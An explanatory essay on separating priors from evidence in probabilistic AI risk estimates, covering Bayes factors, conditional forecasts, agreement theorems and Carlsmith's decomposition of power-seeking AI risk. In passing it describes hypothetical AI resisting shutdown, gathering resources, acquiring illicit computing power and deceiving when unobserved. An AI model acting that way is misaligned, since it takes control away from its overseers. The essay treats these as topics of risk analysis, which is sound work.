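# Separating prior assumptions from evidence in quantitative AI risk arguments

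## How a starting belief and evidence combine into one number

Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are usually given as a single probability. A researcher or panel may put the chance of some disaster, such as human extinction before 2100, at 3% or 20%. That figure depends on their *prior*, the probability they gave the claim before considering a stated body of evidence, and on how much they changed it in response to that evidence. The resulting probability is the *posterior*. Readers can't tell from the posterior alone how much of it came from the prior.

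Anna and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Anna started at 10% and has seen nothing informative since. Ben started at 1%, then rose to 10% after reading test results that he judged eleven times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. If the tests turn out to be faulty, Ben should return to 1%, while Anna should stay at 10%. If the tests are sound and Anna sees the results for the first time, she should rise to 55%, provided she reads them as Ben did. Ben should stay at 10% because he has already counted them. A new result that is unrelated to the tests, and five times more probable if a catastrophe is coming, should move both of them from 10% to about 36%.

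### Bayes' rule in odds and in bits

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The *odds* of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1/9 and 1% is odds of 1/99. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Ben's odds of 1/99 times 11 are 1/9, a probability of 10%. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(E|H) is the probability of evidence E supposing that claim H is true. Then P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to know. The odds of H given E are therefore the prior odds times P(E|H) / P(E|not H), which is the Bayes factor.

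The statistician Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), compares a fair die with a loaded one that lands on six a third of the time. Each six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so it multiplies the odds of loading by 2. Any other face multiplies them by 4/5. Four sixes in ten throws give a combined factor of about 4.2, so someone who had thought loading 1% likely should now think it about 4% likely. Here both hypotheses fix the chance of every outcome, so the Bayes factor is simply the *likelihood ratio*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, scientists often design experiments so that these likelihoods are matters of public fact, and any remaining dispute about the result must then come from different priors. "AI will cause a catastrophe" is harder to handle because it is a composite hypothesis, one that can come true in several ways, each of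 which predicts the evidence differently.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is the *weight of evidence*, and

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Evidence that doubles the odds adds one bit, and evidence that halves them subtracts one. Good learned the method from Alan Turing, who used it to break codes in 1941 and measured evidence in decibans, which are tenths of a base-10 unit. A deciban is about a third of a bit and, in Good's opinion, roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. Good also argued that the weight of evidence could depend only on the two probabilities in the Bayes factor. It does not depend on the prior, which is why anyone can hope to report the prior and the evidence separately.

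| Prior | Prior log-odds (bits) | Bayes factor | Weight (bits) | Posterior log-odds (bits) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Anna) | −3.17 | 1 | 0 | −3.17 | 10% |
| 1% (Ben) | −6.63 | 11 | 3.46 | −3.17 | 10% |
| 1% | −6.63 | 20 | 4.32 | −2.31 | 17% |
| 30% | −1.22 | 20 | 4.32 | 3.10 | 90% |

The bottom two rows show the reverse of Anna and Ben's case. Two people agree that the same evidence carries a factor of 20, but one ends at 17% and the other at 90%. The difference comes entirely from their starting beliefs, though it can look like a disagreement about the evidence because the gap between them grows from 29 to 73 percentage points. Measured in bits, the gap is 5.4 both before and after.

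Percentage points are a poor measure of evidence. Good objected that moving from 1/2 to 3/4 and moving from 3/4 to certainty are both 25-point changes, yet the first needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 3 and the second needs an infinite factor. The distortion is as bad at the bottom of the scale, where many AI risk estimates sit. According to Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, the log-odds scale does not compress differences near the ends. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 3.3 bits of evidence, as does going from 9% to 50%.

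### Getting a Bayes factor from a conditional forecast

Few people can say offhand how probable a given news story would be in a world headed for catastrophe. They find it easier to give a *conditional forecast*, a probability on the supposition that some other event happens. Bayes' rule, rearranged, turns that into a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor of the event = odds of the claim given the event ÷ odds of the claim before the event was known

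*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts of this kind from AI experts and from superforecasters, people selected for their record of accuracy on short-range questions. One event in the study was AI systems cutting off a substantial number of people from things like their money, the vote or the internet by 2030. One superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, or 10% if that event occurred. The odds go from 1/999 to 1/9, so the Bayes factor is 111, or 6.8 bits. The same forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance. The chance of both the event and extinction is therefore 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the forecaster's total extinction risk. If 2030 passes without the event, the extinction forecast should fall by about half.

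McCaslin and colleagues report the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 100 in this case. That ratio nearly equals the ratio of the odds, or Bayes factor, when both probabilities are close to zero, but the two diverge at higher probabilities. The experts in the study gave extinction an average probability of 17%. Conditional on one event (heavy spending on AI with poor signs of safety by 2070), their probabilities rose on average by a factor of 4.2. An expert who started at 17% and made that adjustment would arrive at 71%, which implies a Bayes factor of about 12. Reading the 4.2 as a Bayes factor would badly understate how strong that expert thinks the evidence would be.

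*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two hypothetical forecasters, one worried and one sceptical. Each has found a *crux*, a question whose answer would change their probability for the larger claim, and each gives the crux event a 20% chance. If the event happened, the worried forecaster would go from 25% to 6.2%, and the sceptical one from 1% to 3.37%. These changes are 19 and 2.4 percentage points, but as Bayes factors they are about 1/5 and 3.5, or 2.3 bits down and 1.8 bits up. Measured this way, the sceptic is nearly as responsive as the worried forecaster.

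On the sceptic's numbers, the event would occur in about 67% of the worlds that end in AI catastrophe and about 20% of the rest. These are the likelihoods, and their ratio is the factor of roughly 3.5. To be consistent, the forecasts for "event" and "no event", weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the current forecast. The sceptic's forecasts are 3.37% if the event happens and 0.41% if it doesn't, and 0.2 × 3.37% plus 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%, which matches the current forecast.

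The formula requires the forecast from before the event was known, and a comparison of two scenarios does not supply it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Dividing the odds under rapid progress by the odds under slow progress gives 5.2. This is the Bayes factor for rapid progress divided by the Bayes factor for slow progress, not the Bayes factor for rapid progress alone. How much someone should change their forecast on learning that progress is rapid depends on what they forecast while the pace was still uncertain. Someone who already expected rapid progress would barely change their forecast.

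### Where priors come from

The most familiar source of a starting belief is a *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred in a *reference class*, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable. Choosing a base rate is difficult because one case belongs to many classes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, about 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 died during that year, so an American picked at random had a 0.87% chance of dying. For Americans aged 75 and over, the figure was 8.2%. An 80-year-old American belonged to both groups, so both figures are correct base rates for that person.

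Age can therefore enter the calculation in either of two places. A forecaster can start with an 8.2% chance of death, which already reflects the person's age, or start at 0.87% and treat age as evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10. Both give the same answer, but combining them would count age twice and raise the chance of death to about 47%. So a prior means little unless the forecaster says which evidence it leaves out. Good saw the same problem in the courtroom, where a defendant's prior probability of guilt is far smaller if the jury thinks of a random inhabitant of the world than if it thinks of a resident of the village where the crime took place. Good concluded that it may often be easier to judge the posterior odds directly than to build them up from a prior and a Bayes factor, which is awkward for anyone who wants the two reported separately. Good still thought that the best technique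 was perhaps to split the evidence into pieces and use them to check the overall judgment.

AI catastrophe has no past cases to count, so forecasters must use a reference class from elsewhere or find their prior some other way. One old method is the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no relevant evidence. The result depends on which possibilities are listed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI risk assessment to estimating the chance of rolling a star on a die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. If each hidden face is equally likely to be a star or a blank, the chance is 5/12, or 42%. If a hidden face might also carry some other symbol, and all three possibilities are equally likely, the chance is 1/3, even though the die is the same. Similarly, this method gives catastrophe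 a 50% probability if the possibilities are phrased as "catastrophe or no catastrophe", but that number comes from the phrasing.

Many priors about AI come from a theory of how the world works rather than from counting or symmetry. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and found that the two camps reasoned from different views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity improbable from the outset. The worried camp started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Each view contains a loose reference class and has real history behind it, but the two yield very different priors before anyone has looked at an AI system.

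### What "catastrophic" and "existential" mean

This arithmetic doesn't help if two people are giving probabilities to different events, and in AI risk they often are. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single definition, and the thresholds people use vary widely. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025 alone, about a fifth of the money threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute defined catastrophe for its panel as the death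 of more than 10% of everyone alive within five years, which is more than 800 million people. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance to a much smaller AI disaster by 2050, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of "existential" risk covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that extinction alone is too narrow because a permanent worldwide tyranny, or a collapse from which advanced civilisation never recovers, could be about as bad while leaving plenty of people alive. But the broader definitions are harder to apply. If an existential catastrophe is one in which humanity loses most of the value of its future, survivors couldn't be sure one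 had happened, since a tyranny, for example, might still fall.

Forecasting studies need questions with checkable answers, so they tend to use stricter definitions of existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world population under 1 million or annual output under $1 trillion throughout. An AI takeover that left a few billion people alive and working under permanent subjection would not qualify, though many who worry about AI would call it existential. The choice of question changed the answers considerably. On the strict definition, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. When asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100, the sceptics said 1% and the worried group said 32%.

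A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much a definition can change an estimate, because it asked the same people about both AI catastrophe and AI-caused extinction. Hadshar gives the results for 2100. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the experts' figure was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. For AI-caused extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The change of definition alters the odds by a factor of 4.4 for the experts and 5.7 for the superforecasters, or 2.1 and 2.5 bits. Someone who compared one expert's 12% with another's 3% without checking the wording could think they disagreed about the evidence, when the two might agree about everything.

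## What probability theory says about the split and about agreement

Bayes' rule lets a forecaster divide a belief into a prior and a Bayes factor, but it doesn't determine where to divide it. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% today and would have put it at 1% in 2010. The progress of the 2010s added 2 bits of evidence, and the language models that followed added another 1.46. This person can truthfully report a prior of 1% and 3.46 bits of evidence, a prior of 3.9% and 1.46 bits, or a prior of 10% and no evidence. All three reports give the same posterior, and each is correct for its own starting date. The correct split therefore depends on the stated body of evidence. Two people who compare priors without checking their dates could be comparing a view from 2010 with one from last week.

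Moving the split between prior and evidence can also change how much weight an observation carries. Max H (2024), in the essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, considers someone whose theory of AI gave low odds to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, or to developers controlling such a model as well as they did by training it on human feedback. That result should count against the theory. Once it is in the prior, later papers on other ways of steering the same models should count for very little more, because almost any theory revised to fit that result would predict them. A forecaster who left the first result out and looked at the later papers alone would give them a good deal of weight.

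### The problem of old evidence

The philosopher Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, found a harder version of this difficulty in the history of science. Astronomers had long known that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's general relativity explained the drift, and physicists took that as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the drift before the theory existed, so its probability was already 1. Anything with probability 1 is equally probable whether the theory is true or false, so the Bayes factor is 1. This implies that the drift did not support general relativity, which contradicts the physicists' judgment.

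Philosophers still disagree about how serious this problem is. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says that Glymour made an elementary error, while the blog post *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes a book that ranks it among the most troubling problems for Bayesian accounts of confirmation. The usual response is to ask how probable the drift would have been for someone who did not know about it. This is manageable for Mercury, because physicists can calculate what each theory predicts without using the observed drift.

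Separating the prior from the evidence is much harder for AI. A forecaster who writes down a prior "before considering language models" in 2026 has to guess what they would have believed if they had never seen one, with no record to check the guess against. They also already know their posterior, and could easily choose a prior that makes the evidence look as strong or as weak as they feel it is. A prior that someone wrote down at the time is better evidence of what they believed than one they reconstruct later.

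### Arguments as evidence

Much of the case for AI risk consists of arguments rather than observations. One familiar argument is that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both would help it reach the goal. Someone who reads this for the first time may raise their probability of catastrophe without learning anything new about any actual system.

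Standard Bayesian theory describes a reasoner who already sees every logical consequence of their beliefs and gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so they learn nothing from a valid argument. Real people don't see all of those consequences. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the millionth decimal digit of pi can sensibly give a 10% chance to its being 7, even though arithmetic alone settles the answer.

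I. J. Good accepted that thinking alone can change a probability, and called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". In chess, for example, both players can see the whole position, yet a player reasonably revises their chance of winning with each further move they work out.

The philosopher Daniel Garber gave a different reply to Glymour in 1983. He treated "this theory implies that fact" as a separate claim, which a person can doubt and later learn. On this account, the drift of Mercury's orbit was already known, and Einstein's theory gained support from the discovery that general relativity implies it. That discovery can have a Bayes factor like any other evidence. Suppose a reader thinks that a persuasive argument would turn up for a true claim about AI risk 90% of the time and for a false one 60% of the time, since clever people can argue for many things. Finding the argument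 then has a Bayes factor of 1.5, or 0.6 bits. A reader who put the figure for false claims at 10% would get a factor of 9, or 3.2 bits. Garber's approach allows for such numbers but does not supply them or guarantee that the factor is above 1.

The two replies also lead to different reports of the same change of mind. If an argument takes someone from 1% to 10%, Garber's method gives a prior of 1% and 3.5 bits of evidence. On Good's view, the same person could say that their information supported 10% all along, and report a corrected prior with no new evidence. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every fact and argument and still publish different splits between prior and evidence.

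### Priors inside the Bayes factor

Even when people agree on the split between prior and evidence, and the evidence includes no arguments, the Bayes factor for a composite hypothesis depends on priors. Take as evidence five years in which companies use AI agents widely and no disaster follows. Suppose everybody agrees that this had a probability of 0.9 if a catastrophe would eventually come suddenly, 0.3 if it would come gradually (smaller disasters would probably have shown up first), and 0.95 if it would never come. The probability of the evidence given catastrophe is then an average of 0.9 and 0.3, weighted by the prior probability of each route if catastrophe comes at all. For someone who puts 90% of catastrophe on the sudden route, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Dividing by 0.95 gives a Bayes factor of about 0.88.

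| Share of catastrophe on the sudden route | Probability of the evidence given catastrophe | Bayes factor | Weight (bits) | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.88 | −0.18 | 8.9% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.38 | −1.40 | 4.0% |

Both forecasters started at 10%, observed the same five years and accepted the same three probabilities. Before the five years began, they already disagreed about which route was more likely. If they published only a prior and a Bayes factor, readers would see identical priors and wrongly conclude that the two disagreed about the evidence.

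A second quiet five years would have a different effect from the first, because the first has already made the gradual route less likely. The forecaster who gave the sudden route 10% now gives it 25%. If the probability of a quiet period under each route stays the same, this forecaster's next factor is 0.47 rather than 0.38, and the other's is 0.92. Weights of evidence can simply be added when the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. The two quiet periods are independent given each route but not given "catastrophe", so their separate weights can't simply be added here.

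The obvious fix is to report a separate factor for each route. Compared with no catastrophe, the evidence from the five years has a factor of 0.95 for the sudden route and 0.32 for the gradual one, and both forecasters would accept both numbers. They could then publish their shares for the two routes as priors, so readers could see where they disagree. But the sudden route also combines different possibilities, such as catastrophes in 2030 and in 2090, through one company's system or through many. Forecasters eventually have to stop dividing the routes and average over the possibilities that remain within each one.

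A comment under Max H's essay presents priors on the quantities inside a theory as a harder problem than priors on the theory itself. The commenter reasons that priors on whole theories may matter less, because readers can look at the likelihood ratios and put in their own, whereas priors on the quantities inside a theory can change the ratios in ways that are hard to spot. The comment's example has three theories about American intelligence agencies: they leave AI development alone, secretly speed it up, or secretly slow it down. Progress turns out to be fast at OpenAI and slow at Meta. Whether that favours interference depends on how much the companies would differ without it and how unevenly the agencies could affect them. Each theory needs a prior for such quantities before it predicts anything. If the commenter is right, reporting priors separately from evidence works best for the priors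 that readers could most easily have replaced themselves. Forensic scientists have a long-running dispute over likelihood ratios for much the same reason.

### Agreement between people with the same prior

The best-known theorem on agreement, from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), concerns two people who start from the same prior and then learn different things. If their posteriors for some event are *common knowledge*, those posteriors must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has seen. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

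For example, Alice and Bob both start with a 10% probability for some catastrophe. Alice privately sees a result with a Bayes factor of 4, which takes her to 31%, and Bob privately sees an unrelated result with a factor of 1/2, which takes him to 5.3%. They tell each other only these two percentages. Bob knows that Alice started at 10%, so he can work out that her evidence had a factor of 4, and she can do the same for him. Each multiplies the prior odds of 1/9 by both factors and reaches 18%.

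Bob can interpret Alice's 31% only because he knows they started from the same prior. If he did not know where she had started, her 31% might reflect strong evidence or might just be her prior, and he could not tell how far to move. Reporting priors and evidence separately would solve that problem even if the priors differed. If Bob had started at 1% and both had published their priors, they could still recover each other's factors. Alice would finish at 18% and Bob at 2%, but they would agree completely about the evidence.

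*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, disproves his initial conjecture that real people fail to agree because the conversations would take too long. It shows that two people with a common prior can probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. For a gap of 5 percentage points, that is 400 bits, up to a constant factor. If they want the chance of failure to be at most δ, the bound is on the order of 1/(δε²). The bound does not depend on how much each person knows. The paper also shows that people with limited computing power could imitate the procedure well enough to pass for perfect Bayesians, but the time this takes grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, which makes it impractical.

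Aaronson gives an example of how strange such a conversation would look. Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice says 90%. Before she hears Bob's reply, Alice should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows, but she should not expect him to move only to 15%. Hardly anyone argues like this, and when researchers brought superforecasters and AI experts together to debate AI risk, the two groups did not converge.

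Neither communication nor computation is the main obstacle to agreement, so Aaronson blames the assumption that people share a prior. In Aaronson's view, Sunday school to some extent gives children a prior, rather than evidence for updating a prior over all possible religions. Nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience predicts that people would share a prior. One proposal is to define a common prior mathematically, so that a sequence of experiences is more probable the shorter the computer program that produces it. Aaronson objects that when several possibilities are about equally complex, their probabilities depend on the choice of programming language, which is also arbitrary.

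### Where different priors come from

If people's priors differ, they can still ask where the differences came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagines an earlier self who does not yet know which prior they will get. This earlier self has a *pre-prior*, a set of beliefs about the genes, upbringing or culture that hand out priors, as well as about the world. Hanson then imposes a consistency condition called pre-rationality:

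pre-prior probability of an event, given everyone's priors = your own prior probability of that event

In other words, your prior should be what your earlier self would have believed on learning who got which prior. This condition constrains only one person's beliefs, and different people may have different pre-priors. It is still demanding, because you must believe that your prior would have been different only if the events it covers had been more or less likely, and that other people's priors give you no further information about those events once you know your own.

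Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can consistently accept that their priors were just as likely to have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe. But they would have to accept this if they attributed their difference to ordinary genetic inheritance, which was equally likely to give either prior to either astronomer and has no connection with cosmology. So people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Someone who is gloomier than their sister because of a gene should not let the gene affect their forecasts.

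For AI risk, this means people can investigate a difference in priors. If members of either camp in Rosenberg and colleagues' study think they hold their view of history because of temperament or the profession they happened to enter, then under Hanson's condition they should stop relying on it. Forecasters selected for accuracy have a better reason to rely on their view, because they were selected for being right, though only on short-range questions.

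Not everyone accepts the pre-rationality condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes Hanson's argument as worth careful thought but not clearly right. Most people believe that if a crazy person had programmed them, they would have had crazy beliefs and would have been wrong. This belief violates the condition, which requires the earlier self to accept whatever prior it receives. Aaronson replies to Hanson that working out what you would expect under Bob's prior is very different from adopting that expectation as your own. He thinks that more than one prior may be rational, but not that all priors are equally rational.

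### Merging opinions over a long run of evidence

A different line of theorems drops the common prior and relies on a great deal of shared evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central result in 1962. As Miller and Sanchirico (1996) summarise it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, two people with different priors who watch the same sequence of events will converge in their opinions about its future if they agree on what is possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the result formally for two priors, P and Q. If every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then, with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero as shared evidence accumulates. If P and Q give probability zero to exactly the same events, this convergence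 has probability 1 under both.

This result is strong and needs only a weak assumption, but it sets no limit on how long agreement may take. Suppose that one theory gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a rival theory gives it a 0.01% chance. A year without a catastrophe favours the safer theory by about 0.014 bits. Ten such years provide only 0.14 bits, and it would take about 350 to provide 5 bits. If the more dangerous theory is true, a catastrophe may happen before there is enough other evidence to settle the matter.

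### When the same evidence drives people apart

In the short run, perfectly rational people can respond to the same evidence by changing their beliefs in opposite directions. The physicist E. T. Jaynes described television viewers who hear someone announce that a common drug is unsafe. Viewers who trust the speaker become more worried. Those who think the speaker is dishonest may become less worried, since they would expect an honest person with real evidence to publish it elsewhere. Neither group has made a mistake in probability theory. They disagree about the speaker as well as the drug, and the announcement is evidence about both.

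If the only things to consider are a claim and the evidence for it, two people who agree on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false have the same Bayes factor, so their beliefs must move in the same direction. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) develops the idea that their beliefs can move in opposite directions when one further unknown affects what the evidence means.

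Suppose the evidence is an alarming near miss with an AI system, and the further unknown is whether governments act on warnings. If they do, catastrophe comes mostly in worlds where no warning arrived. If they don't, a near miss is a sign of dangerous technology and nothing more. Two forecasters agree on these probabilities:

| | Near miss if a catastrophe is coming | Near miss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
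| Governments act on warnings | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Governments ignore warnings | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Both forecasters start with a 10% probability of catastrophe and, for simplicity, treat government behaviour as independent of catastrophe until a near miss occurs. One is 90% sure that governments act on warnings, so the near miss has a Bayes factor of 0.43 and lowers that forecaster's probability of catastrophe to 4.5%. The other thinks there is a 10% chance that governments act, so the factor is 2.3 and the probability rises to 21%. If they then learned for certain what governments do, they would agree again, at 3.6% if governments act on warnings and 25% if they don't. Evidence about governments would bring their estimates closer together, while more near misses might do little.

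### Whether everyday evidence bears on unprecedented catastrophe

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from 2026, goes much further and argues that ordinary evidence can hardly settle questions like AI catastrophe. The author calls a probability *canonical* if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it and lead everyone towards the same narrow estimate. The author says the chance of AI catastrophe is not canonical, because a theory that predicts doom and a theory that predicts safety both fit everything that has happened so far. The likelihood ratio between them therefore stays near 1, and the priors barely change. The author calls this "evidential screening".

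As its running example, the essay uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mocked the comparison with a parable about an asteroid cult. The author treats the two outlooks as programming languages. A future that is short to describe in one language can be long-winded in the other, and a theory with a shorter description gets a higher prior. (Bostrom does not commit to a number for doom, as the author concedes in a footnote, and runs the calculation for everything from 1% to 99%.)

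The essay's main theorem puts a floor under the resulting disagreement. Sort theories into a high-risk group, in which the chance of catastrophe is h, and a low-risk group, in which it is l. Suppose one framework favours the high-risk group by k bits and the other favours the low-risk group by k bits, while the evidence can shift either of them by at most c bits. Leaving aside theories that fit neither group, the two overall estimates differ by at least

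(h − l) × (1 − 2 / (1 + 2^(k − c)))

With h at 60%, l at 2%, k at 5 and c at 1, the gap is at least 51 percentage points, with one framework giving at least 57% and the other at most 5%. If c is also 5, the formula no longer guarantees a gap. The gap also has an upper limit, because the difficulty of translating one framework into the other limits how far apart their priors can be.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the sizes of k and c, which the author does not measure. The author says only that doom is "perhaps" simple in one framework and complicated in the other. The claim that c is small is much more plausible for some kinds of evidence than for others. It is about right for a short run of uneventful years, since a quiet decade provides only 0.14 bits. But the author also says that a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors. On the two theories above,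 with annual risks of 1% and 0.01%, a thousand safe years would favour the lower-risk theory by a factor of about 21,000. The author's claim is true only if the doom theory gives the same probability to those thousand safe years as its rival does, and few people who worry about AI hold a theory like that.

A commenter on the essay argued that aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still estimate their chance of extinction if they saw one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. The author agreed, but answered that the aliens already know the mechanism from observing gravity elsewhere, whereas people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI. The commenter also argued that there is plenty of relevant evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and that a perfect reasoner could settle the debate with what is available now, if only by simulating a million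 civilisations as they build superintelligence. The author replied that unlimited computing power does not provide unlimited data. If doom by deceptive AI and safety through stable institutions both predict exactly the present world, calculation cannot distinguish between them.

The author's argument depends on the assumption that the two theories predict the same history, which the commenter denied. Theories of deceptive AI and of stable institutions make different predictions about how models behave when they think nobody is watching, and about how companies respond to bad test results. Forecasters also name observations that would change their estimates a lot, as McCaslin and colleagues' superforecaster did with an event worth 6.8 bits. The essay still has a point, because forecasters will usually see the weaker evidence. That superforecaster thought the event very unlikely, and its absence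 would lower their odds by only one bit.

The essay's second argument is that new evidence often makes people disagree more. If an AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws, someone in Yudkowsky's framework might see evidence that capabilities are advancing faster than control, while someone in Bostrom's might see a warning that will alert governments to the danger. The author models the gap between their log-odds as a random walk in which some observations widen the gap and the rest narrow it. If more than half widen it, the two may never agree. If fewer than half do, they eventually agree, but it can take many observations. With a gap of 10 bits that changes by half a bit at a time, agreement takes 50 observations on average when 30% of them widen the gap and 200 when 45% do.

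This is the same effect that Jern and colleagues described, and it is real. But the gap in log-odds doesn't show whether two people are converging, because it stays the same even when they agree completely about the evidence. Their probabilities still converge, because both approach 0 or both approach 1. After 20 bits of shared evidence for a claim, someone who started at 1% and someone who started at 30% would both be above 99.99%.

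The author also objects to the definition of the event. Saying that humanity has permanently lost its potential means that after some date it never recovers. Any rule for classifying simulated futures must be applied after a finite time, so a later recovery could always prove the classification wrong. The author shows that reducing these errors takes information that neither computation nor data can provide, so forecasters must supply it from their own frameworks. This is similar to Greaves's point that survivors could not be sure an existential catastrophe had happened, but more technical. The objection doesn't apply to questions with a deadline, which are the kind used in most forecasting studies.

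The essay recommends that rival camps agree in advance on precursors, which are observable events that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. It also requires them to agree beforehand on which way each event should move their estimates. Agreeing on precursors is good advice, but agreeing on the direction is unnecessary, as Rosenberg and colleagues' two hypothetical forecasters show. They disagree about which way their crux event should move their estimates, yet its occurrence would shrink the gap between them from 5.0 bits to 0.9. If the event failed to happen, the gap would grow to 6.7 bits. The camps do need to write down both forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

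### Working out what a hypothesis predicts

Writing down such forecasts is hard, and Max H thinks it is most of the work in real updating. To say how probable some evidence is if a theory is true, a person has to imagine living in a world where the theory is true, in enough detail to work out what else would follow. This is easy for a biased coin, because a world with a biased coin looks just like ours. For somebody else's theory of how advanced AI will develop, it may be harder than describing the theory in a way its supporters would accept. Max H notes that even the people who proposed the main theories often cannot do it.

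A person also needs at least one theory that explains most of what they have seen. A detective with no idea how the murder could have happened cannot say how probable a muddy boot would be if the butler did it. Max H considers it premature to talk of updating at all, even in a general direction, until there is a candidate explanation.

This suggests another way to read the likelihood ratios near 1 in the screening essay. Two theories may fit the same history because they predict the same things, or because nobody has yet worked out what either predicts. In the second case, more thought could separate them without new data, much as Garber supposed that a physicist could learn something by deriving Mercury's orbit from an existing theory. The only way to find out which case applies is to try to derive the predictions.

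Max H thinks people can work with likelihood ratios without first settling their priors, and leave the rest to prediction markets and events. The commenter with the three theories about intelligence agencies would answer that those ratios also depend on priors. Max H suggests replacing "this should be an update" with a full sentence that names the observation, the two pictures of the future it is supposed to distinguish, and why it is more likely under one of them. Someone might write that GPT-4's abilities make a gradual transition more plausible than a future in which an AI quickly develops molecular nanotechnology, and then say why. A critic can dispute that reason without knowing the writer's prior.

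## Risk estimates built by multiplying steps: Carlsmith's report and its reviewers

In a *risk decomposition*, a forecaster splits a catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiplies the probabilities. The best-known one for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joe Carlsmith published while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He comments on every number, so a reader can look for the prior and the evidence at each step.

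Carlsmith examines whether humanity will permanently lose power by 2070 to AI systems that it no longer controls. He focuses on *APS systems*, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. They make plans to pursue objectives and can predict roughly how gaining more power would affect those plans.

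| Premise (by 2070, given the earlier ones) | Probability | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | Models, surveys and personal forecast |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Reasoning about which tasks need planning |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Theory about how training shapes objectives |
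| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Incentives and historical analogy |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Judgement |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Value judgement |

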